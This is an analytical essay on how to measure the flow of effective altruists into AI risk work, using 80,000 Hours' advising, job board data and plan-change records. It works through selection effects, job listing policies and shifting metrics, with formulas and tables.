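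Romain Barbe's story suggests that 80,000 Hours' earlier coverage of many causes also brought people to AI. Barbe found the site while searching for ways to do good through work, and would have skipped a website about AI. Years later, existential risk had become a top priority for Barbe, and AI received the largest part of Barbe's donations in one year. One story can't show how common this route is. But 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, so even a modest change in whom it attracts could change who joins the movement. If people who care about global health stop joining while people who worry about AI continue to, the share of effective altruists starting AI risk work will rise even if no existing member changes direction.

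Many critics wanted a separate brand. Rockwell would have preferred a sister organisation for AGI, while 80,000 Hours kept at least a lean version of its broad service. Koehler replied that the team had considered a second website and had not ruled it out, but that it would take a lot of time and work when the matter was urgent. Koehler also thought an organisation not committed to any particular cause should tell its audience which problems it considers most pressing. Fenwick answered a suggestion that 80,000 Hours spin out its work on other causes by saying that it had no separate segment to spin out, since the new strategy continued the direction it had followed for many years.

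Jakob Lohmar argued for the old model on the grounds that at least one EA organisation should give career advice across causes, and that if there is one, it should be 80,000 Hours. Jason, another commenter, replied that there should be a strong organisation for AI risk careers right now, and that only 80,000 Hours could become one quickly. The staff can't do both jobs well, so the choice depends on which gap matters more over the next few years and which one somebody else could fill more easily. Lohmar thought that the organisation's history and reputation suited it better to the general role.

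In the announcement, 80,000 Hours admitted that other causes would become more neglected, and named organisations that could help. Animal Advocacy Careers advises people who want to work on animal welfare, and Probably Good gives career advice across causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) works on building the EA community. 80,000 Hours also invited someone to start a careers service for the parts of biosecurity or nuclear security that don't overlap with AI.

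It was less clear whether these organisations were ready. NickLaing, one of the sharpest critics of the announcement's tone, called the existing alternatives minnows by comparison. Ula Zarosa asked whether CEA could quickly set up its own job board and advisory service covering all causes. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, wanted such resources to exist but said CEA lacked the staff and was not the right home for them for now. He hoped Probably Good would take on much of the work, as it had just announced that it was restarting its advice calls.

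A successful handover would distort the figures too. Suppose 100 people who want to work in global health go to Probably Good for advice instead of 80,000 Hours. They would be missing from 80,000 Hours' records, so its users would look more interested in AI as a group, even though all 100 may take the same jobs they would have taken otherwise.

Geoffrey Miller objected from the other side, doubting that any safe path to AGI exists. Miller thought 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies in the hope of making them safer, because the companies gained a reputation for caring about safety and kept racing. Koehler was less pessimistic and said the new focus would include work on how to pause AI development. Someone who shares Miller's view might also leave safety researchers at large AI companies out of a count of people working on AI risk,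 on the grounds that their jobs increase that risk.

Another, more philosophical complaint was that 80,000 Hours now treated the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours similarly describes itself as neutral between causes and says that its activities would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

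untanglerfish asked for a specific public commitment to return to the broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people in other causes that the change was reversible. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but also set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Neither the announcement nor the May 2026 strategy gives a figure or a deadline. In early 2026, when staff pushed back their AGI forecasts, they changed the wording but kept the focus. That is reasonable if they still expect AGI within about a decade, but it suggests that a moderate slowdown would not be enough to bring the old service back.

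### Why figures from before and after do not compare

The higher bar in advising causes the clearest break in the data. Bowerman quoted the advising team as saying it would still talk to people considering any of the top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply "a higher bar" to applicants not primarily interested in AI. The application form asks which problems applicants consider most pressing, so advisers can weigh the answers before offering a call.

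In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 600 favour AI and 400 favour something else. If the advisers accept 15% of everyone, close to the real ratio of calls to applications in 2024, they speak to 90 people who favour AI and 60 who don't, so the AI share is 60%. The next year, the same people apply with the same plans, but the advisers accept 15% of those who favour AI and only 5% of the others. They then speak to 90 people who favour AI and 20 who don't, and the AI share rises to 82%.

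In general, if a fraction *p* of applicants favour AI, and the advisers accept a fraction *a* of them and a fraction *b* of the rest, then

$$\text{AI share of advisees} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and the share interested in AI is the same among advisees as among applicants. When *b* is smaller than *a*, the share is higher among advisees. Anyone who knew both acceptance rates could calculate *p* from the share among advisees, but an overall acceptance rate is not enough.

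Applicants may respond to the new policy as well, and the advisers may use the time they save to accept more people who favour AI. Each makes the share rise further:

| Invented case | Accepted, favouring AI | Accepted, favouring other causes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for everyone | 90 of 600 | 60 of 400 | 60% |
| Higher bar for other causes | 90 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 82% |
| Higher bar, and half of the others stop applying | 90 of 600 | 10 of 200 | 90% |
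| Higher bar, with the free calls given to people who favour AI | 130 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 87% |

The size of the effect is unknown, but the reported cut of about 20% in calls gives a rough idea if it fell entirely on people who favour other causes. In the example, 150 calls would become 120, with 90 for people who favour AI and 30 for the rest, and the AI share would rise from 60% to 75%. The rise could be smaller, because the review doesn't show how the cut was divided and advisers had already favoured AI for several years. That earlier preference also means that the figures from before 2025 are not a neutral sample of applicants.

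The number of advisees who favour AI is a somewhat safer measure than their share, since it stays at 90 in the first three cases. But it rises to 130 in the last case, again without anyone changing plans, and the advisers' outreach to people who could soon contribute to AI safety would also raise it. Any later record of what advisees went on to do has the same weakness, because it covers only people the advisers chose to speak to.

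80,000 Hours also changed its reporting at about the same time. For 2023 to mid-2025, it published a deliberately minimal review, revised some older figures because its tracking methods had changed, and dropped others. 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* explains that shorter updates every six months have since replaced the longer reviews. The cut in paid marketing also began in 2025, and the job board changed what it lists. A jump in almost any series that year could therefore have several causes inside 80,000 Hours, in addition to growth in the number of AI jobs on offer.

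## Job advertisements on the 80,000 Hours board

In 2024, about 23% of the vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board concerned AI, up from about 15% in 2023. Both percentages are approximate because each combines two figures that 80,000 Hours published separately. They depend on how many AI jobs employers advertised, but also on where the board's staff looked and which jobs they thought worth listing.

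### How a job gets onto the board

80,000 Hours staff regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, and hear of other jobs from experts, colleagues and members of the public. They list a job if it could help someone work on a problem that 80,000 Hours considers pressing, or build "career capital", meaning the skills, contacts and credentials to do so later. When they know the employer and the type of job, the review normally takes less than a minute, according to 80,000 Hours. They spend longer on unfamiliar organisations and sometimes ask an outside expert. In 2019 they looked at about 20,000 advertisements and posted 1,000.

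Listings have tags for the problem area, the main skills required and the level of experience, from entry-level to senior (ten years or more). When staff include a job for the training it offers, they tag it "career development", and users can hide jobs with this tag. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, gives the examples of learning about policy at a think tank and getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation. Someone who takes the think-tank job may go on to AI policy or may never work on it, so a listing with this tag is weak evidence of a move into AI risk work, even if an effective altruist gets the job.

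Staff take listings down when they expire, and sometimes earlier. Barnes once removed all the opportunities at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, after reading news about it, and did not announce the decision at the time. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a job's removal whether anyone was hired.

80,000 Hours thinks the board is more likely to miss jobs in fields its staff know less about, at organisations too new for them to know, at employers with too many vacancies to sift, and outside the US and UK. It tells users that the number of jobs in a problem area fluctuates and is "not a sign" of how important the staff think that area is. The staff know AI best, so the gaps are probably larger in other fields.

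### The turn towards AGI

After 80,000 Hours decided in March 2025 to concentrate on AGI, Barnes kept listing jobs in other fields but changed how the board presented them and how staff spent their time. Staff added tags to highlight the most important jobs and tested sorting jobs by relevance as well as date. The page that had shown the top organisations in each problem area now focused strongly on those with jobs that could help AGI go well, including some in biosecurity.

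In forum comments collected as *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, Barnes said the higher bar for other causes would mostly affect global health, animal welfare and climate change. Barnes was still glad to list jobs at charities that evaluators such as GiveWell already recommended, which were easy to share. But staff would shift much of the time they had spent searching for new jobs and weighing borderline ones to AI safety. 80,000 Hours accepted that it might miss less established organisations as a result. A new malaria charity could therefore hire several effective altruists in 2025 without any of the jobs appearing on the board.

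In July 2026 Barnes announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would no longer list mid-career or senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and effective altruism itself were unaffected. Barnes responded to the objection that some people would do their best work outside AI by arguing that every field needs operations, strategy and communications, so a person's fit for a job usually doesn't depend on the cause it serves.

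Entry-level and junior jobs in the three fields stayed on the board, and staff slightly widened the criteria for them. Barnes hopes that people who take these jobs will develop skills they can later use in work on AI. This makes counts of jobs by cause harder to interpret, because a junior job at a malaria charity counts as global health even though the board lists it largely as preparation for work on AI.

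The new rule will raise AI's share of listings even if employers advertise the same jobs as before. If a board has 100 jobs, including 25 in AI and 20 mid-career or senior jobs in the excluded fields, removing those 20 raises the AI share from 25% to 31%. The real effect may be smaller than in this example, because Barnes said the number of jobs unrelated to AI had not dropped dramatically, partly because of the wider criteria for junior ones.

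In the same announcement, Barnes reported that since the change of focus in 2025, roughly 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. "Relevant" probably includes biosecurity, since Barnes counts it among the risks that AI makes worse. Because these figures measure clicks, Priya, the consultant who clicked on nine AI vacancies and then joined a malaria charity, would be in the 88%.

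Clicks also depend on what users see first. By default the board shows the newest jobs at the top, but it has offered two other orders based on the formula

$$\text{score} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{rating} + 1}{d^{\,k}}$$

where the rating is the staff's own, *d* is the number of working days since publication, and *k* is 1.8 in one order and 1.1 in the other. Between the first working day and the tenth, a job's score falls by a factor of about 63 when *k* is 1.8, but only about 13 when it is 1.1. The lower value therefore keeps jobs that staff rate highly near the top for longer. If staff rate AI jobs above others, users who choose either order will see more of them and probably click on more of them.

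People with other interests may also have gone elsewhere. During the debate over the AGI decision, Ula Zarosa asked whether the Centre for Effective Altruism could set up a job board for all causes. In April 2026 the Centre began listing full-time jobs on a board that had previously offered internships, volunteering and part-time work. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (Hasselblad, 2026) reported that monthly visitors had risen from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to about 7,900, and that 48% of visitors did not use other popular boards for EA jobs. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers have job boards too. A growing AI share at 80,000 Hours is partly a division of labour among these boards. Adding their totals together would count most of the full-time jobs at 80,000 Hours twice, because the Centre's board copies them.

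### The AI share of postings

The number of vacancies tripled between 2020 and 2024, and the number of clicks on them grew more than sixfold, according to totals in 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter article from early 2025, gives averages of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024.

| | Vacancies | Clicks | Clicks per vacancy | AI-related postings | AI share |
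|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 | | |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 | | |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 | | |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 | 756 | 15% |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 | 1,260 | 23% |

The AI postings in the table are the monthly averages times twelve, and the share is that number divided by all vacancies:

$$\frac{12 \times 63}{5{,}210} \approx 14.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{12 \times 105}{5{,}498} \approx 22.9\%$$

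Rounding in the monthly averages could move either result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation assumes that postings were counted the same way in both sources, for instance when an employer advertised one job in two cities, and that "AI-related" meant the same thing in both years. 80,000 Hours warns that its judgements about what to include and how to categorise it are difficult and sometimes mistaken.

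AI postings rose by 504 between 2023 and 2024 while the total rose by 288, so postings on everything else fell by 216, or about 5%. This was before 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI. Some of the rise in AI postings may be due to better searching, since 80,000 Hours says it has become better at adding jobs over the years. AI postings climbed throughout 2023 and levelled off in 2024, so the 67% increase between the annual averages mostly reflects growth during 2023. They reached a new monthly record in January 2025.

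A dataset that Barnes shared with an outside analyst allows a rough estimate for 2025. It contains 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. If its definition of an AI job matches the newsletter's, the newsletter's averages imply that about 1,870 to 2,020 of these postings appeared by the end of 2024, depending on how many of the 2023 jobs were posted before mid-March. That leaves 115 to 125 a month from January 2025 onwards, 10–20% above the 2024 average. If the board listed its usual total of about 5,000 vacancies a year, AI's share would be 28–30%.

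Barnes gave a count of biosecurity jobs posted in 2025 by level of experience, and the categories add up to 287. If the count covers the whole year, that is about 24 a month, or roughly one biosecurity job for every five in AI. Barnes was replying to rjain, a forum user who had argued that biosecurity often selects for people with a lot of experience. The count included 113 jobs open only to entry-level or junior candidates and 40 open only to senior ones. In response, rjain said that many of the supposedly junior jobs were expressions of interest, part-time projects, or full-time jobs that were also open to senior candidates or required a master's degree or doctorate. AI postings could have the same problem.

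### Skills and employers

The analyst used the 3,654 postings to find out which skills AI safety employers wanted. Each posting had one or more skill tags from 80,000 Hours, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Skill | Share of AI postings |
|---|---|
| Research | 43% |
| Policy | 24% |
| Software engineering | 21% |
| Operations | 19% |
| Information security | 19% |
| Management | 14% |
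| Outreach | 7% |

The figure for operations is probably too high, because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. Data, legal and finance skills each appeared in under 3% of postings. The most common pairs of skills were research with policy (11%) and research with software engineering (10%), which means many research jobs were not purely technical.

The tags reflect what staff selected as well as what employers wanted. For example, postings that required policy skills increased after mid-2023, and 80,000 Hours noted that this coincided with its own decision to rank AI governance and policy first among its recommended careers. Governments were also becoming more interested in AI at the time, and the counts can't separate the two causes.

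The postings came from 540 organisations. The analyst first used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the organisations by type, but it misclassified many private companies as nonprofits, so the analyst switched to simpler rules. For instance, employers with "university" or "college" in their names counted as academic, and only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek counted as AI companies.

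| Employer | Postings | Share of 3,654 | Largest employer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 18% | Anthropic, 253 |
| Nonprofits (53 organisations) | 440 | 12% | |
| Public institutions | 386 | 11% | UK AI Security Institute, 215 |
| Academia | 229 | 6% | |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 53% | |

The four groups total 1,700, under half of the postings. Many of the unclassified employers are small companies, but a good number must be nonprofits. According to the newsletter, nonprofits posted more AI jobs than companies or governments did for most of 2023 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with only 440 nonprofit postings in three years. The 18% and 12% figures are therefore unreliable estimates of the proportions of AI safety jobs in industry and nonprofits, respectively.

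Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute account for 468 postings, or 13% of the total, so their hiring plans alone could noticeably change the board's figures. They also affect the mix of skills on the board. A third of the UK AI Security Institute's postings called for software engineering, compared with 12% at other public institutions. Anthropic's needs were close to those of the other AI companies, where 49% of postings called for information security, the most common skill, and 37% called for research.

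### From an advertisement to someone starting work

The number of advertisements can differ from the number of people hired. One advert may fill five jobs, or none if the employer finds nobody suitable. An employer that fails to hire in the spring and advertises again in the autumn adds two postings and perhaps one recruit. The analyst thought such cases were too few to change the percentages for skills much. That is a reasonable guess about the percentages, but it doesn't help estimate how many people were hired.

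Many jobs are never advertised on a public board. Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement happen without a public posting, and was agreeing with someone who would not be surprised if 30–50% of all paid jobs were filled outside open hiring rounds. If the figure for senior hires is 80%, only one in five comes through an advert. Postings could also rise without any increase in hiring if AI safety groups began to advertise jobs they had previously filled through friends.

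The person who gets the job doesn't have to be an effective altruist. Barnes says that many of these jobs require a lot of background knowledge of effective altruism or AI safety. At small nonprofits, this probably favours people from the movement. A security engineer hired by Google is much less likely to come from the movement. Some hires only move from one AI safety group to another.

These steps can be put into one formula. Let *N* be the number of AI adverts on the board in a year, *h* the average number of hires per advert, *q* the fraction of those hires who are effective altruists, and *n* the fraction of those effective altruists who are new to AI risk work. Let *v* be the fraction of all effective altruists starting AI risk work whose jobs appeared on the board. Then the number who start AI risk work is

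$$A = \frac{N\,h\,q\,n}{v}$$

With the 1,260 adverts of 2024 and invented values for everything else, the result can vary tenfold:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per advert (*h*) | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Effective altruists among them (*q*) | 20% | 50% |
| New to AI risk work (*n*) | 50% | 70% |
| Moves whose job was on the board (*v*) | 70% | 40% |
| Effective altruists starting AI risk work | 126 | 1,323 |

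The number of adverts could still track growth if the other quantities stayed about the same from year to year, but there are reasons to doubt that they did. If the staff get better at searching, *v* and the number of adverts rise even without extra hiring. As a field becomes better known, more of its recruits come from outside the movement and *q* falls. Clicks per vacancy more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that competition for each job increased, though not every click leads to an application. Interest can also come from people with no particular wish to work on AI. In February 2025, when the Trump administration began looking for federal jobs to cut, 80,000 Hours saw more searches for jobs in Washington.

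The board also leaves out ordinary jobs, so the AI share of its postings could easily be more than twice the AI share of new jobs that effective altruists take. Suppose 100 effective altruists start new jobs, 40 in the kinds of work the board lists and 60 as teachers, doctors or programmers. If 23% of the 40 go into AI risk work, that is about nine people, or 9% of the total.

Collecting vacancies directly from employers avoids relying on the judgement of the board's staff. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) did this on 17 June 2026, taking all 69 open jobs from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers, judging by the title or a stated minimum of two years' experience or less.

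Jobs on the board look less senior than the 69 in the snapshot of eight organisations. Of the board's 3,654 postings, 349 (about 10%) had titles such as director, head or chief. Part of the gap may exist because the snapshot also counted titles such as "principal". The board may also list relatively few senior jobs, or these eight organisations may hire unusually senior people. The snapshot is too small to tell which.

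The snapshot counts jobs open at one time, while the board's monthly figures count new ones. The 69 open jobs would mean about 35 new jobs a month if jobs stay open for two months on average, or 69 if they stay open for one. Only repeated snapshots could show how quickly jobs open and close. The method also replaces one form of selection with another, because it covers only organisations whose hiring software publishes vacancies in machine-readable form.

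AIS Hiring Snapshot kept Anthropic's vacancies separate on the grounds that most of them are not safety work. 80,000 Hours lists only the Anthropic jobs it considers useful, and people have argued for years over whether it should list any.

### Jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2023 an AI safety organiser called Remmelt wrote to 80,000 Hours to complain that its board promoted jobs at companies racing to build more powerful AI. Some of the jobs, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, had no obvious connection with safety. Staff removed one engineering job and kept most of the others. When Remmelt repeated the complaint in public early in 2024, staff removed another job, for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, defended the wider policy, saying that for some readers a job at a leading AI company could be the best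 next step even if it had nothing to do with safety.

The argument grew after news stories in spring 2024 about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (Raemon, 2024) argued that the company had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to put serious work into existential safety. Two groups of safety researchers had left, and several people in the second said they no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. The company had also used secrecy agreements that made it hard for former employees to criticise it, so their silence was not reassuring. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a strong moral compass might do some good there, but thought a job board was the wrong way to find them because it reaches people who know little about the company. Raemon also opposed listing jobs at Anthropic, but with less confidence.

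Barnes agreed with much of the criticism of OpenAI's conduct and had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety, but thought that listing a job endorsed only the job, not the employer. The board had already stopped listing OpenAI jobs only loosely related to safety, but still listed those in information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that security jobs were worth filling even at a reckless company, because it would be bad for the world if the company's models leaked to competitors.

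Several critics thought users would miss the distinction between a job and its employer, because they trust 80,000 Hours and see a page of jobs it describes as "handpicked". Barnes changed the note on OpenAI's listings to say that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions there but not necessarily others. About a month later, another revision added a link to concerns about how the company treated employees. Raemon called this an improvement. Remmelt was less satisfied and pointed out that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

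One commenter defended the listings, arguing that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for someone who cared about safety to have them. Raemon replied that the departures suggested such people could achieve little there. Another critic, Elizabeth, asked whose plans an OpenAI safety listing would improve, since anyone qualified for the job must already know about the company. A commenter who had been defending the board's general approach largely accepted this, and concluded that listing the safety jobs did little good but also little harm. If so, the listings cause few career moves, though the people who take the jobs still count as talent moving into AI.

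80,000 Hours has since narrowed the policy Hilton described. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) summed up the organisation's position as "it's complicated" and advised readers to judge by the particular job and company. Barnes later said that the board does not list jobs at the leading AI companies that involve making AI more capable, and that it would never list a job it thought harmful in the hope that a kinder person would do less damage in it. The wider dispute has continued, and *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

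A count of people moving into AI risk work should classify jobs by their purpose, so it should include a sincere safety researcher even if critics are right that the research mostly helps OpenAI's reputation. But people also disagree about the purpose. One critic gave only a 55% chance that a job OpenAI advertised as "safety" had much to do with existential safety, and a 25% chance that it did more good than harm for existential safety. Only the 55% estimate bears on whether to count the job, and another commenter thought it too low for jobs whose descriptions clearly concerned existential risk.

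The 3,654 postings provide an estimate of how much the answer changes the AI share. Of the 645 at AI companies, 501 had a research or information security tag and 144 had neither. The table applies the proportions from all three years to the AI postings of 2023 and 2024, and keeps all vacancies in the denominator.

| AI jobs that count as AI risk work | Postings out of 3,654 | Share in 2023 | Share in 2024 |
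|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3,654 | 14.5% | 22.9% |
| All except company jobs outside research and security | 3,510 | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| All except those at Anthropic | 3,401 | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| All except those at the six AI companies | 3,009 | 11.9% | 18.9% |

Excluding every job at an AI company would lower the 2024 share by only about four percentage points, and the share would still have risen since 2023. The rise would disappear only if at least 462 of the 645 company postings dated from 2024, and the threshold is higher because some dated from 2023.

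The policy change distorts comparisons between companies. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. OpenAI may well have advertised fewer such jobs after its safety researchers left. But Barnes had also adopted a stricter standard for listing OpenAI jobs partway through that year, so the board may have excluded some that it would previously have listed.

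## Career changes that people report

Between 2013 and 2018, 80,000 Hours recorded more than 3,000 "plan changes", which are reports from people who said the organisation had changed the career they intended to pursue. Because these reports track people rather than vacancies, they are a closer measure of talent flow than job advertisements. They suggest that by 2017 AI had become the most common destination among the people 80,000 Hours influenced most. But most of the reports record intentions rather than actual moves. Staff also changed the counting method at least five times between 2015 and 2019, and the fullest breakdown by cause dates from 2016.

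### What counted as a change

In the first version, from 2014, a significant plan change was a shift of at least 20 percentage points in how likely someone was to pursue a particular mission, cause or next step. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* gives the example of a reader who thinks they have a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school, then changes these to 75% and 25% after reading an article. The person had to credit 80,000 Hours with the shift, and staff had to be able to identify the new information that caused it. Staff found 107 cases up to December 2013. Of these, 58 came from a survey, 20 from an evaluation of coaching (the old name for advising) and 19 from a blog post. Staff already knew of the other 10.

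The earlier test relied on 20-point changes in people's confidence about their career plans, but few people know their plans that precisely. A rise from 80% to 100% confidence in the same career also technically qualified, though staff never counted such a case. In 2015 staff switched to a simpler test, set out in 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*. It required a person to tell staff that 80,000 Hours had "caused them to change the career path they intend to pursue", in a way the person thought would increase their lifetime impact.

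A plan change had to be more than a change of opinion, but it didn't have to involve a new job. A would-be academic who now wanted to enter politics counted, as did a mathematician who moved to economics and someone who kept the same career but gave away an extra 10% of their income. (The threshold for donations was 20% until October 2015.) Someone who came to see AI as the most pressing problem but changed neither their work nor their donations did not count.

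80,000 Hours had recorded 1,854 plan changes by the end of November 2016, according to its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016). Late that year, staff began asking people what their change involved, and 446 answered. People could choose several answers. Weighted by estimated impact, 55% of the changes included looking for a job that would build better career capital, 28% included work on a different global problem, and 24% included the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income.

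Staff at 80,000 Hours developed two replacements in 2019. The first, "top plan changes", covered the few cases staff thought accounted for most of 80,000 Hours' impact. They investigated these cases in depth and expressed their value in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", roughly years of work at the height of a career, with later years counting for less. The second, "criteria-based plan changes", covered more people and was quicker to rate. In the 2022 user survey, a person met the criteria if they took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

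Priya, the hypothetical consultant who told 80,000 Hours she would move into AI policy and then joined a malaria charity, shows how much the definition matters:

| Measure | What staff counted | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 analysis | A shift of 20 points or more in someone's plans | Counts |
| 2015 definition | A report of a changed career plan, for the better | Counts |
| Weighted points, from October 2015 | The same reports, rated by estimated impact | Counts, until staff hear about the malaria job and revise her rating |
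| Top plan changes, from 2019 | The few most valuable cases, after investigation | Doesn't count |
| Criteria-based changes, from 2019 | A new job or course, at least 30% likely to be due to 80,000 Hours | Counts only if 80,000 Hours had that much to do with the malaria job |

The criteria-based measure is the best of these for tracking talent flow because it requires an actual move. If it counted Priya at all, it would correctly record her as having gone into global health.

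### How a few cases came to dominate the total

The early method of measuring impact multiplied the number of significant plan changes, *N*, by the value of the average one, *v̄*:

$$\text{impact} = N \times \bar{v}$$

Staff counted career changes (*N*) every month and estimated their average value (*v̄*) every year or two, which kept the count separate from the harder judgements about value. Measuring talent flow requires only *N*.

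In October 2015 staff began to combine the two by giving each change a rating of 0.1, 1 or 10 for its expected counterfactual impact. They called the sum "impact-adjusted significant plan changes":

$$P = \sum_r r\,n_r$$

where *n* is the number of changes with rating *r*. The 1,854 changes recorded by November 2016 came to 1,504.8 points, an average of 0.8 each.

The top rating of 10 soon seemed too low. The changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 included 16 moves to EA organisations and changes by three very wealthy donors, probably the three people who 80,000 Hours (2016) says each intended to give away more than $100 million. In 2017 staff added ratings of 100 and 1,000. In 2018 they dropped the 0.1 rating and started recording negative changes, in which they had made someone's career worse.

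The table uses totals for 2013 to 2018 from the 2018 annual review and typical cases from its long appendix, both by 80,000 Hours (2019).

| Rating | Typical case | People | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the Giving What We Can pledge | 1,986 | 1,986 | 31% |
| 10 | Starts graduate school, aiming at AI safety | 133 | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | Becomes an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 20 | 2,000 | 32% |
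| 1,000 | Makes a similar move with ten times the impact | 1 | 1,000 | 16% |

The 21 people in the bottom two rows are 1% of the total but account for nearly half of the points. (The official total was 5,981 points rather than 6,316, because staff subtracted downgrades and counted only the difference when they upgraded a case.) Staff thought that even these weights were too close together and that 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 would be more accurate. With those weights, the same 21 people would account for about two thirds of the points.

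The dollar estimates were just as top-heavy. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) valued all the changes recorded so far at $55.8 million, meaning that staff would have considered that amount in extra donations equally good. One person accounted for $20 million, or 36%. The staff's range for that person was $0.7 million to $60 million, which alone could have put the total anywhere from $36.5 million to $95.8 million. Staff thought they would have valued the same person at around $3 million a year earlier. The $17 million increase exceeded the combined value of all 1,500 changes rated 1, but did not represent any additional people entering a field.

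### Why the points fell in 2018

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 13 | 57 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 487 |
| Rated 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| Rated 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Rated 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Points | 93 | 266 | 614 | 1,084 | 2,211 | 1,713 |
| Points with the updated weights | 89 | 299 | 771 | 888 | 3,072 | 2,068 |

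Points fell by 23% in 2018, or 33% with the updated weights, mainly because nobody new received a rating of 1,000. Excluding the one such case in 2017, the total would have risen by about 30%. Staff had put the chance of finding another at only 25–50%, so the fall didn't surprise them.

The number of changes rated 1 fell mostly because staff put less effort into finding them. They removed several prominent appeals to fill out the survey, and completed surveys dropped from 6,680 to 3,909. They also became stricter about rating changes 10, which they thought had lowered that count by about 20%. They had fewer advisers than planned because one was unexpectedly away for more than six months. Changes rated 100 rose from two to ten, but these usually take years, so most resulted from earlier work.

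Some of the decline was probably real, though. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, concluded that 80,000 Hours had produced fewer plan changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. Todd's leading explanation was that rapid audience growth from 2015 to 2017 had brought a one-time gain from reaching many people who were easy to persuade. For 2020, Todd reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net increase of 11 top plan changes, because staff added 12 and removed an old one that no longer qualified.

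Staff had already downgraded nine old cases from a rating of 10 by the end of 2018. A more serious correction followed in 2019, when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for it than the review had. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

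80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered that year. After investigating, it found that five changes previously rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard. If all five were among the 21 recorded by the end of 2018, they made up nearly a quarter of the total. Staff had been too optimistic about how easily they could redirect someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to the EA community, which might have helped them make the same move. Staff said they would now be very unlikely to take such a claim at face value.

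Cotra's finding halves the estimate of what 80,000 Hours caused but doesn't change the number of people who moved, so it is a smaller problem for a measure of talent flow than it first seems.

### Who reports a change

Staff learn about most plan changes by asking people. In 2016, five to ten people a week filled out a survey on the website, and staff sent it to all newsletter subscribers once a year. They also asked people who used their online career tools, attended workshops, received coaching, or took the Giving What We Can pledge after hearing about it from 80,000 Hours. That year, 30% of points came from the online tools, 29% from workshops and coaching, and only 10% from the annual survey.

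80,000 Hours didn't accept every report. In September 2017, 353 people reported a change without having had coaching or attended an event, and staff confirmed 66 such changes that month, 46 of them at the lowest rating. In 2018 staff began to skim the website surveys for changes that might rate a 10, and to estimate how many rated a 1 from a random sample of the rest. For the most valuable changes, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study and asked people in the field to estimate the person's potential. They followed up these cases for years, but not the hundreds of smaller ones, so a change rated 1 could easily stay in the total long after the person had dropped the plan.

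80,000 Hours records each career change under the year its staff heard about it. The 2014 analysis counted 107 changes by the end of 2013, but the later tables list only 21 for 2013, probably because staff learned of many of the 107 through a survey in 2014. In 2017, the average person with a change rated 10 had first used the website about two years earlier, so a jump in AI plan changes that year could reflect what people read in 2015.

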